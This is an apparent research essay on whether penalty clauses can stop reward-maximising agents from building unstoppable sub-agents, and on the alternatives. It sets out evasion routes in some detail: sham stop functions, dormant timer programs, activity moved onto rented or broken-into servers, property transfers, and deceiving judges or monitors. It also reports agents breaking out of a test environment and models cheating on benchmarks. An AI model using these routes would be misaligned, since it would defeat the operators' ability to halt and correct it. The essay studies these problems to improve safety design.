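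Under present law an AI system can't hold title to a lathe, so "owned by the agent" has to mean property that its operator has placed in its charge. Giving agents wealth of their own carries a separate risk. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that agents designed to value their own financial resources could come into hazardous conflict with the people they work for. It would be safer if the operator kept the list of the agent's property and the agent couldn't edit it. But then someone would have to approve every purchase and sale, which would slow down a busy factory.

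### Stopping as low physical activity

Once the boundaries are in place, Holtman thinks designers could "somewhat safely" define "stop" as minimising some basic physical measures in the parts of the world the agent owns. He mentions motion and the speed of certain energy conversions. One way to write this is

$$A(x) = \sum_{z \,\in\, \mathrm{Own}(x)} \big( w_1 \times \mathrm{Motion}(z) + w_2 \times \mathrm{Power}(z) \big)$$

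where $\mathrm{Own}(x)$ is the set of things the agent owns in world state $x$, $\mathrm{Power}(z)$ is the rate at which $z$ converts energy, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ put the two measures on one scale. After the press, the clause subtracts points according to $A(x)$ in every step.

Defining the terms by property and physical activity fits Holtman's model of the world. His mathematics treats the agent, its sub-agents, people and falling apples all as physical processes, with no categorical distinction between them. Because the model doesn't single out sub-agents, a clause that uses the word "sub-agent" needs a definition from outside the model.

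Under these definitions, the penalty still applies if the agent replaces the engine line's controller with a timer, because the line still moves and draws power even though it may no longer be an agent. If the line halts for one step, the penalty returns when it restarts. The definitions also cover a line the agent bought second-hand, which a clause about things "originally created by the agent" would miss. Because sold cars belong to the customers, the agent has no reason to disable them. The remaining loophole is to have an outside firm build and own the line.

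$A(x)$ describes whether things have stopped, but before the press the clause must test whether they could stop. Holtman's threshold term $g_c$ suggests a way to do this, since it is based on what an agent maximising $R_S$ could achieve from the present state. Designers could similarly calculate the lowest activity the agent could reach within, say, five steps of a stop order, and apply the penalty in $g$ if that figure is too high. The agent would then lose points for a line without a stop receiver from the day it built the line. However, the clause would depend on the agent's forecasts as well as on meters.

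The meters need protection too. The 2020 car-factory model assumes that sensors work. In his later paper, Holtman encrypts the traffic between the sensors and the agent's computing core and surrounds important sensors with a guarded zone. He accepts that the agent might still stage fake scenes in front of a sensor. An agent could similarly fool an electricity meter by connecting a generator on the wrong side of it.

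### Minimising activity or limiting it

"Minimise" and "bring below a limit" give the agent different incentives. Suppose the factory draws 600 kilowatts during production. After an orderly shutdown it draws 4 kilowatts, of which 3.5 go to a pump that cools a chemical vessel and the rest to a fire alarm and some lights. The "minimise" version of the clause subtracts one point per kilowatt in every step, while the "limit" version subtracts 100 points in any step when the factory draws more than 10 kilowatts.

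| State of the factory | Power drawn | Penalty if the agent must minimise | Penalty with a 10 kW limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In production | 600 kW | 600 | 100 |
| Orderly shutdown | 4 kW | 4 | 0 |
| Pump off as well | 0.5 kW | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everything off | 0 kW | 0 | 0 |

An agent that must minimise gains 3.5 points a step by switching off the pump. Over unlimited steps with a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 35 points, so the agent will take any action that loses it fewer than 35 points to get the pump off. It then turns to the alarm, the lights and anything else still moving. A lower rate per kilowatt would reduce the points it is willing to give up for each of these, but the work would still have no natural end.

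The effort partly limits itself, because the agent's own computers and tools are on its property and add to $A(x)$. But outside contractors who bring their own tools add very little, so the boundary and the word "minimise" together give the agent a reason to hire other people to keep its property still.

With a limit, the agent has no reason to reduce its power use further once it is below 10 kilowatts. Although Holtman wrote "minimization" in his first paper, the physical safety rules in his later one are limits. Under one of them, the agent loses points if a new object comes within 5 metres of its computing core. An activity limit could be set the way engineers check a bridge design, which passes if the calculated force on every steel part stays below the part's strength divided by a safety factor, such as 3. If the smallest production line worth worrying about draws 30 kilowatts, dividing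 by 3 gives a limit of 10 kilowatts. This works only where safe idling needs less than 10 kilowatts.

A flat penalty above the limit has a defect of its own. If one 30-kilowatt line jams and won't stop, the agent loses 100 points a step whether or not it halts the other lines, so it may as well keep them running. Designers can fix this by charging only for the excess:

$$\text{penalty} = k \times \max(0,\ A - L)$$

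With a limit $L$ of 10 and a rate $k$ of one point per kilowatt, the agent loses 590 points per step in full production, 20 with only the jammed line running, and none after an orderly shutdown. The agent now reduces its penalty by halting part of the factory, but gains nothing by cutting the last few watts. A line that draws 3 kilowatts can still run without penalty, because adding its draw to the other 4 kilowatts keeps the total below the limit.

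The penalty also has to exceed what the agent can gain by ignoring it. To achieve this, Holtman's design for protecting the computing core caps the reward for cars at twice the output he expects over the next few months, then sets the penalty just large enough to cancel the most the agent could earn. If the factory is expected to make ten petrol cars a step, the cap is 20 cars, or 40 points, and a penalty of 100 is ample. The cap rules out unknown windfalls within the car term, which make $K$ so hard to choose, but it also leaves the agent no incentive to make more than 20 cars a step, even if people want them.

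### Cranes, pumps and sleeping programs

Some things are dangerous to stop abruptly. Suppose a crane on the agent's site is holding a two-tonne load ten metres up, and its hoist has no brake, so the motor has to keep pulling. Cutting the power brings the crane to rest fastest but drops the load. The load releases about 196 kilojoules and travels ten metres whether it falls or is lowered slowly, so a measure that adds up energy or distance gives the agent no reason to lower it slowly. Slow lowering even measures slightly worse, because the motor has to run. Under a 10-kilowatt limit, the crane can keep holding the load, but only until the power fails.

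A better measure would also penalise high speeds, which rules out dropping the load, and stored energy, which rules out leaving it in the air. But many harmless or useful things store energy, so the agent would also be penalised for the battery that keeps the fire alarm working.

The cooling pump shows why total energy is a poor guide to safety. If the vessel needs two days of cooling, the pump will use about 600 megajoules. Without cooling, suppose the chemicals would overheat and release 500 megajoules in ten minutes. An agent that minimises total energy conversion would do better to let the chemicals overheat. Under the 10-kilowatt limit, the agent would keep the pump running, because the release would average more than 800 kilowatts.

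Many plants need far more than 10 kilowatts to stay safe. Perez contrasts an escalator, which one button can stop, with a process plant, which must be shut down in sequence, and notes that the EU AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state" without defining that state. A clause could exempt particular equipment, with a maximum power and an end date for each exemption. Holtman similarly proposes backup power for the agent's core and its safety-critical sensors and actuators, enough to complete a shutdown procedure written into the reward function. He observes that keeping the procedure up to date may be hard once the agent starts redesigning the factory. A list of exemptions would also go out of date, and the agent could use each exemption to run something else on power that doesn't count toward the limit.

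A dormant program defeats both versions of the measure. Suppose the agent leaves a program on a switched-off machine, with a timer that will restart an engine line 100 steps after the press. At the moment of the press nothing moves. The agent does expect a penalty later, but discounting makes it tiny. Even 10,000 points a step, starting 100 steps from now and lasting for ever, is worth only about

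$$\frac{10{,}000}{1 - 0.9} \times 0.9^{100} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

today, or little more than one petrol car. In a factory that runs for 25 steps, it is worth nothing.

Inspectors could search stored programs for timers, but that test would not be physical. To keep the test physical, the clause could instead count every machine that still has a live power supply and require the agent to open an isolating switch that only the operators can close. Opening the switch would also cut power to pumps and alarms unless they are wired separately, and a mistaken stop would be hard to reverse.

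The limit doesn't prevent slow computation, which needs very little power. A 5-watt computer can order engines from a supplier by email all year, and the 6 kilowatts that remain below the limit after an orderly shutdown could run 1,000 of them. An agent that had to minimise its power use would switch them off, so "minimise" works better here than a limit. Designers could set a limit close to zero for computers and network links and keep 10 kilowatts for everything else. But somebody would then have to classify the equipment, and some of it, such as a cooling pump with a computer as its controller, would fit both categories.

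### Moving the activity outside the boundary

The agent owns all these machines. But a program it runs on a server rented from a cloud provider adds nothing to $A(x)$, because the agent doesn't own the server.

Agents can also act on machines that their developer neither owns nor rents. Perez reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A clause that counted only OpenAI's property would not have covered any of the activity on Hugging Face's machines.

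Extending the boundary to everything the agent has a right to use would cover rented servers, while extending it to everything the agent actually uses would also cover servers it has broken into. But the agent can't be told to minimise the power of a server that other customers are using, so the measure has to divide the server's power between accounts. A provider's records can do this for a paying tenant, but hardly for an intruder. Perez would place duties outside the agent. He wants the law to require a working means of halting such a system at every point where a halt is possible, and to let authorities order emergency interruptions at the infrastructure level. This would cover activity that no ownership clause covers, but it would place the burden on companies that may have had nothing to do with building the agent.

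The agent can escape the penalty even more simply by giving property away. If it signs the engine line over to a supplier, $A(x)$ immediately falls by the amount the line was drawing. This will often take fewer resources than a stop receiver. If the clause is in $R_S$ and the agent has Holtman's correction $f_c$, it has no reason to give the line away before the press but may do so immediately afterwards. If the clause is in $g$, the agent has a reason to give the line away as soon as it exists.

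Creditors have long faced the same trick. Under the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, a model law for American states, a court can undo a transfer that a debtor made in order to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. Courts look for signs of that intent, such as secrecy, a transfer to an insider, or a debtor who keeps control of the transferred property. They can also undo some transfers without proof of intent, such as when an insolvent debtor sells something for much less than it is worth. A clause could borrow the more objective of these tests and keep counting a line after a transfer if the agent received too little for it, still directs it, or still takes its engines.

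The borrowing works less well for an honest sale. A creditor loses nothing when a debtor sells a machine at full price, because the debtor then holds money of equal value. But the person who pressed the button wanted the machine to stop, and selling it at any price doesn't achieve that. The clause would therefore have to count a sold line until the buyer connected it to the stop signal. If the buyer later disconnected it, the agent would gain by sabotaging the line on the buyer's premises, which is the kind of interference the boundary was meant to prevent. Checking the connection only once, at the time of sale, removes that motive but lets the buyer disconnect the line later.

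If a firm is jointly owned, the clause could count the line's activity in proportion to the agent's share. An agent with 40% of the firm could then sell all but 1% and cut its penalty to a fortieth. The sale wouldn't reduce its reward, which depends on cars and not dividends. If the clause counted only majority holdings, the agent would hold 49% and avoid the penalty.

Company law deals with concealed ownership by considering who controls a company as well as who holds its shares. British companies must register anyone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes, and anyone who exercises significant influence or control in some other way. A clause on this model would count the engine line if the agent gave the orders, whoever legally owned it. But someone would have to judge whether the agent's influence was "significant", and the main reason to define the terms by property was to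 avoid such judgements. The other shareholders also have rights, so, as with the hobby club, the agent can vote to halt the line, withdraw its money and refuse the engines, but it can't cut the power on its own.

A sub-agent may also have no owner. For example, a program could earn money and pay for its own servers through an account in a false name. Designers could treat anything ownerless as the property of whoever released it, but this requires knowing where it came from, so the definition would again depend on origin.

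Holtman ends his first paper by proposing a method that depends less on definitions written in advance. He argues that the most important function of $R_S$ is to make the agent quickly accept authorised changes to $R_N$. People can then write a new $R_N$ that refers directly to a harmful sub-agent and rewards the agent for ending its activities, step by step if necessary. He expects this to be easier than defining a safe shutdown beforehand. To use this method on the ownerless program, people would first have to find the program, and they would need a working agent to send after it. An agent that has minimised motion and energy conversion in everything it owns would be unavailable, because it has already switched off its own computers.

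## The case against penalty clauses

Soares and colleagues think penalties are the wrong approach, even though designers could keep repairing a clause based on property each time they found a way around it. Their 2015 paper rejects penalties before introducing any mathematics, including one for "constructing new agents without shutdown buttons".

### The motive that a penalty leaves in place

Their example is about deception. An agent maximises a function $U$, but its programmers meant to give it a different one, $U^*$, and will correct the mistake if they notice it. The agent expects to score less under $U$ after a correction, so it has a reason to convince them that $U$ is the function they intended. Suppose the programmers foresaw this and put a penalty for deception into $U$. A correction would still lower the agent's expected score by just as much, so the agent still has a reason to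 mislead them. It now does best by looking for some exotic way to influence their beliefs that $U$ doesn't define as deception.

Soares and colleagues consider running that search a design error. Even if the programmers are confident that the agent will find nothing, they have still built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. The paper compares this to a toaster that burns bread to a crisp. The sensible fix is to change the heating coil, rather than install a refrigerating element to compete with it. For an agent, that means a design with no incentive to deceive anyone or escape the button.

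How well this carries over to sub-agents depends on how much the agent gains from an unstoppable one. If the agent still values petrol cars after the press, installing a stop function on a second petrol line would give up the 200 points that line could earn in the endless factory. The agent would then have a strong reason to look for a line that nobody can stop and that the clause doesn't count.

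Holtman's correction $f_c$ removes most of that reason, because the agent then gains nothing from a line's ability to keep running after the press. Leaving out the stop receiver saves it only perhaps 1 point. However, the clause gives this agent a new reason to look for loopholes, because the definition of "stoppable" now affects its score. If the clause subtracts 50 points, the agent can avoid that loss by bringing the count to zero, and installing a working receiver is only one way to do that.

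Holtman rejects penalties in a related case. An agent with his input terminal might manipulate people into uploading a reward function that gives it an enormous or even infinite reward at every step. He considers adding penalty terms that detect manipulation, but with so much at stake he expects the agent to be "very motivated to find and exploit loopholes" in them, so he uses an indifference correction instead. His suggestion of a penalty clause for sub-agents is consistent with this as long as much less is at stake there.

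### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, makes a related argument about repeatedly patching a reward function. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers reward an imaginary AI for human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on any list, then to a separate machine that administers heroin, and then to paying people to administer it. Each penalty works against the plan that prompted it, but the AI then finds a similar plan that the penalties don't cover.

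*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly, since the agent was attempting it. Similar behaviour often shares the features that made it score highly, so the agent may turn to it without having any preference for similarity as such.

Arbital lists three preconditions for an agent to find loopholes in a rule. The agent must choose actions by their consequences, or by some other search that can find a similar option when one is blocked. The domain must be too complex for the designers to describe all the relevant alternatives. The designers must also be unable to specify exactly what they value. A rule against playing in the centre of a noughts-and-crosses board would have no loopholes, because the designers can check every square.

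A reward-maximising agent in charge of a real factory meets all three conditions, since it can hire contractors, write software and buy kinds of machine that nobody has thought of. Holtman's simulated factory doesn't meet the second condition, because the agent could choose only between a stoppable line and an unstoppable one. It had no loophole to use when it chose the stoppable line under $g_c$. A simulation would have to offer the agent sham stop functions and outside contractors before its results could count for or against the objection.

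Arbital recommends reversing the list, so that the agent may use only the kinds of plan people have approved. For sub-agents, this could be a catalogue of permitted machines. The agent would then have to wait for approval before building anything new, and someone would have to decide how far it could modify a permitted machine without new approval.

### What the theorems prove

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when one reward function can safely stand in for another. The true reward is what the designers care about, and the proxy is what they write down. A policy $\pi$ fixes what the agent does in each situation, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward expected from following it. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

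$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

An agent that switches from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves its written score and makes things worse.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Leaving rooms out is harmless here as long as together they matter no more than any one room left in. A clause about sub-agents is unlikely to pass that test, because even if it omits only machines on timers, the agent can build as many of those as it likes.

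The main theorem covers an agent that can follow any policy, including policies that choose actions at random. For such an agent, the proxy and the true reward are always hackable unless they rank every policy in the same order or one of them scores all policies equally.

An invented example shows how little this may mean in practice. Suppose a second line is worth 100 points. Adding a working stop function lowers the score by 1 point. Adding a sham one, which halts the line for a step and then restarts it, lowers the score by 1.5 because it is harder to program. The clause subtracts 50 points for a line with no stop function and nothing for the sham. The designers would also subtract 50 for no stop function, but they would subtract 48 for the sham, since it at least pauses the line.

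| What the agent builds | Score with the written clause | Score the designers would give |
|---|---|---|
| Line with a working stop function | 99 | 99 |
| Line with a sham stop function | 98.5 | 50.5 |
| Line with no stop function | 50 | 50 |

Both columns rank the three lines in the same order. A policy of tossing a coin between the first line and the third is worth 74.5 points in either column. The sham line scores higher than the coin toss under the written clause, but the designers would rank it lower. The pair is therefore hackable, even though an agent that maximises the written score builds the working stop function.

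So the theorem doesn't prove that a clause will fail. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. The definition also counts a clause as hackable whether it is too harsh on a harmless hobby club or misses a dangerous machine. For an agent limited to a finite set of policies, they prove that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but that proxy need not resemble any clause a designer would write.

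A more worrying corollary is that the main result still holds among policies that come close to the best possible proxy score. In the table, the sham line scores only half a point less than the working one under the clause, but 48.5 points less by the designers' standards. An agent that always finds the exact maximum will avoid the sham line, but a trained system that gets within 1% of the maximum might choose it.

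The theorem assumes a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the present state and action. A clause about what was "originally created by the agent" fits these assumptions awkwardly because it refers to the past. Holtman includes a complete record of the past in each state. This satisfies both assumptions for a simple factory that runs for 25 steps, but a factory that runs forever has infinitely many possible records, so the number of states is no longer finite.

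*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under some base policy, which might be the way people run the factory now. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition so that such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that is best for the proxy does worse by the true reward than the base policy. The clause in the table passes this test, because the best policy under the clause is also the best by the designers' standards. A clause written for ordinary machines will probably match its designers' judgment of ordinary machines. It may not match their judgment of machines that the base policy would never produce, which is a problem if the agent's best plan involves them.

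Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that leave out some of what people value. They model a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Total value rises at first, then falls, eventually below where it started. The same happens if the designers reward any other pair.

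Because resources are scarce, if something the proxy doesn't include is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise something the proxy does include. So if the process settles down, everything the proxy doesn't include is at its minimum. The engine line fits this result well. $R_S$ doesn't include the line's stop receiver, so the agent leaves the receiver out and puts the freed resources into cars.

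A second theorem gives conditions under which the total loss has no limit. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned quantity must be able to fall far enough. The result applies only partly to a penalty clause, because a factory with room for ten uncounted machines can do only limited damage. An agent that can keep building new factories has no such limit. The theorem also requires the proxy to rise with every increase in any quantity it mentions. A cap on the reward for cars, which Holtman uses in a later design, breaks this assumption. Once production reaches the cap, leaving out another receiver earns the agent no more reward for cars.

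Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can get steady improvement by revising the proxy at regular intervals, if the agent wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too fast. This works only if people can still revise the proxy or switch the agent off. That condition is awkward for a clause about unstoppable sub-agents, because the clause is supposed to help protect that ability.

### Models that exploit a score against instructions

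No published experiment seems to test a penalty clause about sub-agents on a modern AI system, but several test whether language models exploit a scoring rule after being told not to.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the tasks' written descriptions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. It instructed models to stop and report flawed tests, and not to write code just to get past them. On a set of realistic software repairs, GPT-5 still cheated in 76% of tasks when one expected answer was wrong, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems where one expected answer was wrong, it cheated in 2.9%.

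Some models changed the tests, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that passed them without following the description. The second kind of cheating is closer to exploiting a loophole, because it complies with the ban but defeats its purpose.

On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, strict instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% of cases under loose instructions to 1%. Another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated in 33% of cases under strict instructions.

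Agents could not pass ImpossibleBench honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three prediction tasks, two of which had an honest solution as well as a planted shortcut. The shortcut raised the score on public data but was useless on fresh data. AI judges classed 60.2% of runs as exploiting it, and 54.0% when the instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts. The warning cut GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. For six of the seven agents, the records of most exploiting runs showed that the agent had recognised the problem.

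These results are good reason to treat loophole-seeking as a practical concern. But the experiments used prompt instructions, which don't subtract points, so they are weak evidence about whether a penalty would deter an agent whose choices depend on points.

The trend in newer models has also become less clear. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that, across five sets of tasks, violations generally became more common with successive releases until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. The rates depend partly on what opportunities each task offers. *CheatBench* (2026) still finds cheating common among current agents, and warns that a low score shows only that an agent ignored the opportunities planted in the test. An agent could likewise ignore every loophole that a clause's testers thought of and use one they had missed.

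### When the loophole costs more than compliance

A reward maximiser has no special liking for loopholes, so it uses one only when that costs less than complying. Let $c$ be everything the agent loses by making a line stoppable, $\ell$ the cost of the cheapest loophole, and $K$ the total discounted penalty for leaving the line unstoppable. The agent then loses

$$\min(c,\ \ell,\ K)$$

and does whichever of the three things is cheapest.

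| Stop function, $c$ | Cheapest loophole, $\ell$ | Penalty, $K$ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | Installs a working stop function |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | Uses the loophole |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50,000 | Uses the loophole |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | Accepts the penalty |

Once an agent loses less by using a loophole than by complying, a bigger penalty changes nothing. The designers have to reduce the loss from complying or increase the loss from using the loophole. The indifference correction helps reduce the loss from complying, $c$. For the agent that still values petrol cars after the press, $c$ is about 200 points, so almost any loophole is worth using. With $f_c$ it is about 1 point, so a loophole that loses the agent 5 points is no longer worthwhile.

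Holtman ran a simulation showing that a small change in payoff can reverse such a choice. At step 3, an agent with $f_c$ can press its own button or disable it, and either action multiplies that step's car production by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.99, the agent would lose a tenth of a petrol car, or 0.2 points, by doing either, so it leaves the button alone. With a factor of 1.00, it is indifferent. With a factor of 1.01, it would gain 0.2 points, so its best plans are to press the button or disable it.

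This supports the reply, because once the correction has removed the large motive, a trivial disadvantage to disabling the button is enough to protect it, though a trivial gain is also enough to make the agent disable it. Holtman thinks designers can usually keep the factor below 1. In his example, a remote centre regularly sends the agent a signed message that permits it to keep using $R_N$, and the agent treats silence as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, and either would take substantial resources. He adds a penalty for any object that enters a safety zone around the agent's core, and accepts that the agent may find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

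Designers can concentrate their security on one button, but they can't do the same for every machine an agent might build over many years, and $\ell$ is the effort required by the easiest loophole the agent can find for any of those machines. This effort also falls as the agent becomes more capable. A sham stop function that would take an engineer a month to program might take the agent a few seconds.

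Experiments suggest that language models exploit shortcuts less when doing so is harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found that simple changes to harden the environment cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks. The difficulty of honest work seems to matter too. Models that almost never exploited shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. In BAITBENCH, the exploit rate was 70.7% with 100 data samples and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suspect that larger datasets make the honest pattern easier to find, although the rate didn't fall in this way for the most commonly exploited shortcut.

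Zhong and colleagues also tested letting models stop and flag an impossible task for a person. This option cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the software repairs with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A penalty clause could similarly deduct fewer points if the agent openly reports a machine that it can't make stoppable. The deduction would have to be larger than the number of points the agent loses by installing a stop function, or the agent would report every machine and install nothing. It would also have to be smaller than the number it loses by using whichever loophole loses it the fewest points. If installing a stop function loses the agent 1 point and using that loophole loses it 5, a deduction of 3 would work.

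### Letting a judge apply the clause

The designers could also leave the clause vague and appoint a judge who understands its purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes how people who draft contracts may leave them incomplete because they expect an adjudicator with better information to fill the gaps later. The agent would then lose $K$ points whenever the judge found that it had, in substance, created an unstoppable sub-agent. A sensible judge would count the line that restarts after one step as such a sub-agent, but not the hobby club.

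The agent's score now depends on what the judge believes, so the agent gains as much from persuading the judge that a machine is stoppable as from making it stoppable. This brings back the deception problem, except that the agent now has a reason to deceive the judge instead of the programmers. The agent can still exploit a gap, but the gap is now between what the judge believes and what is true, not in the clause's wording.

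Even a mediocre judge seems good enough at first. If the judge detects a fraction $d$ of evasions, the agent expects to lose $dK$ by evading. With $K$ at 50 and a loophole that saves half a point, the expected loss exceeds the saving at any detection rate above 1%. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to monitor other models for cheating, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of attempts on the shorter problems and 42% to 65% on the software repairs. At a 42% detection rate, the agent would expect to lose 21 points to save half a point.

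But this treats every evasion as equally likely to be caught. An agent that can predict its judge will choose one that the judge misses, for which $d$ is close to zero even if the average is high. The cheating models in the experiment were trying to pass tests, and a model trying to fool the monitor might have escaped detection much more often.

Judges also disagree about unclear cases. The two main AI judges in BAITBENCH gave the same verdict 93.6% of the time. But on the task whose data contained no pattern, one judge found exploitation in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. A judge deciding what counts as a sub-agent would also face unclear cases, such as a supplier that takes the agent's advice but not its orders. The agent could ask for a ruling before it builds anything, but the ruling would be only as reliable as the agent's description of what it plans to build.

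### Whether a leaky clause is better than none

Soares and colleagues claim only that penalties are unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility. A penalty clause could still prevent accidents without providing that understanding. An electric kettle may have a thermal fuse that nobody expects to blow, and the fuse doesn't show that the heating element is badly designed. A penalty clause used as one layer among several is similar, provided that the agent has little to gain by defeating it.

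A penalty clause can make a failure harder to see. Without the clause, an agent with $f_c$ leaves out the stop receiver to save 1 point, and anyone who sends a test signal can see that the line doesn't respond. With a clause and a loophole that takes away only half a point, the agent builds the line that restarts after one step, so the operators think they can stop it and may not take other precautions. In this case they would have been better off without the clause. Nobody knows how common such cases would be, and it depends on how many points an agent would lose by using loopholes that haven't been found yet.

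People also disagree about whether anyone will build the kind of agent the clause is for. In a comment under the Arbital article, a reader named Paul largely accepts the argument but thinks maximising an explicit goal with ad hoc penalties looks so "totally doomed" that sensible developers will build something else. The article's author suspects the alternatives, such as agents that act on human approval, will also turn out to maximise something over a rich set of options once developers work out the details.

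Thaman's comparison of two related models gives the author's side some support. DeepSeek-V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained for higher reward using reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The increase is large, but a pure maximiser would have taken every shortcut that increased its reward.

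## The case for penalising influence instead of sub-agents

A clause about sub-agents can fail to cover a production line on a timer, one built by an outside firm or one with a sham stop function, yet all three leave the same ten engines on the factory floor in every step. Designers could instead penalise the agent for the engines or, more generally, for any difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been without the agent, so that nobody would have to decide which machines are sub-agents.

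### Influence that passes through other machines

Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *The subagent problem is really hard*, turns to penalising influence because he thinks a sub-agent is almost impossible to define. He points out that sub-agents can defeat other limits besides an off button. For example, an AI allowed only a certain number of computer cycles can use them to build a second AI with no such limit.

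Methods for reducing an AI's impact help because they aim to limit its influence whether it acts directly or through a sub-agent. They don't prevent the AI from creating sub-agents or require it to destroy them. Armstrong welcomes this approach but doubts that it is robust. If the definition of influence has loopholes, the sub-agents will still exist and could exploit them. For example, a penalty that counts engines over the next 25 steps would miss a program that activates at step 100.

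An influence penalty also doesn't depend on whether anyone can halt a machine. Suppose it subtracts half a point for every extra engine. An agent with Holtman's correction $f_c$ plans roughly as if nobody will press the button. It expects the line to make ten engines a step with or without a stop receiver, so it expects to lose the same 5 points a step. If the agent loses 1 point by adding the receiver, it leaves the receiver out. The penalty may lead the agent to build a smaller line, or none, but it gives the agent no reason to make the line stoppable. This approach therefore works only if it keeps influence so low that an unstoppable machine does little harm.

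Keeping influence that low is difficult because useful work also influences the world. At each step, the ten electric cars that people want change the world about as much as ten unwanted engines do. A penalty heavy enough to prevent every harmful effect might leave the agent with nothing worth doing.

### Erasing every trace

In the variant Armstrong considers "probably the most promising" for controlling sub-agents, the agent would try to ensure that nobody could later detect that it had existed. A sub-agent would presumably be a trace of the agent's existence, so the agent would have a reason to remove it.

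In the car factory, this agent would dismantle the engine line before finishing. But the cars it has sold are also traces, as are its accounts, the log of what it built and its operators' memories. Designers would have to exempt all of these, and a sub-agent might fit one of the exemptions.

The agent could also hide a trace instead of removing it. A dormant program on a stranger's server doesn't reduce the agent's score if the designers' test for traces doesn't cover that server. Worse, the agent then has a reason to destroy the records that people would use to find the program.

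### Attainable utility preservation

Later work made the idea of limited influence more exact. *Be Considerate* (2021) gives a common form for penalties of this kind, which in simplified notation is

$$r - \beta \times d(s, s')$$

Here $r$ is the agent's normal reward, $s$ is the state its action leads to, and $s'$ is a baseline state. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Designers have to choose the measure and the baseline.

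Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the distance by how much an action changes what the agent could achieve. They designed their method, attainable utility preservation, for agents with a faulty reward function, such as a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment before anyone can correct it. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has yet written that goal down.

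The designers first choose some auxiliary reward functions, $R_1$ to $R_N$. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted total the agent could collect if it took action $a$ now and then did its best to maximise $R_i$. The agent computes the same figure for doing nothing, written $\varnothing$, and adds up the differences:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

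The agent calculates how well it could do on the auxiliary rewards if it tried, but it doesn't pursue them. An invented example with two auxiliary rewards shows the calculation for an agent considering melting down a lathe.

| Auxiliary reward | Attainable after doing nothing | Attainable after melting the lathe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gears made | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Steel in store | 30 | 35 | 5 |

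The penalty before scaling is 15. Turner and colleagues divide it by the total attainable after doing nothing, here 80, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. They then multiply the result by a weight $\lambda$, 0.67 by default, so melting the lathe reduces the agent's reward by about 0.13.

The 5 points of extra steel count against the agent because Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off would be able to achieve far more by hiding in the factory than by doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from hiding.

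The method was tested in five small grid worlds. Five auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour, even when they were drawn at random. But an agent in these worlds could only move one square or wait. It could not build another agent, so the results are not evidence about sub-agents.

### What the baseline should be

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but then the agent loses points for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

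A second candidate is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This baseline creates an incentive for the agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that is carrying it to be thrown away. If the robot had never acted, the vase would be gone, so the robot can collect its reward and then throw the vase away itself to return the world to the baseline.

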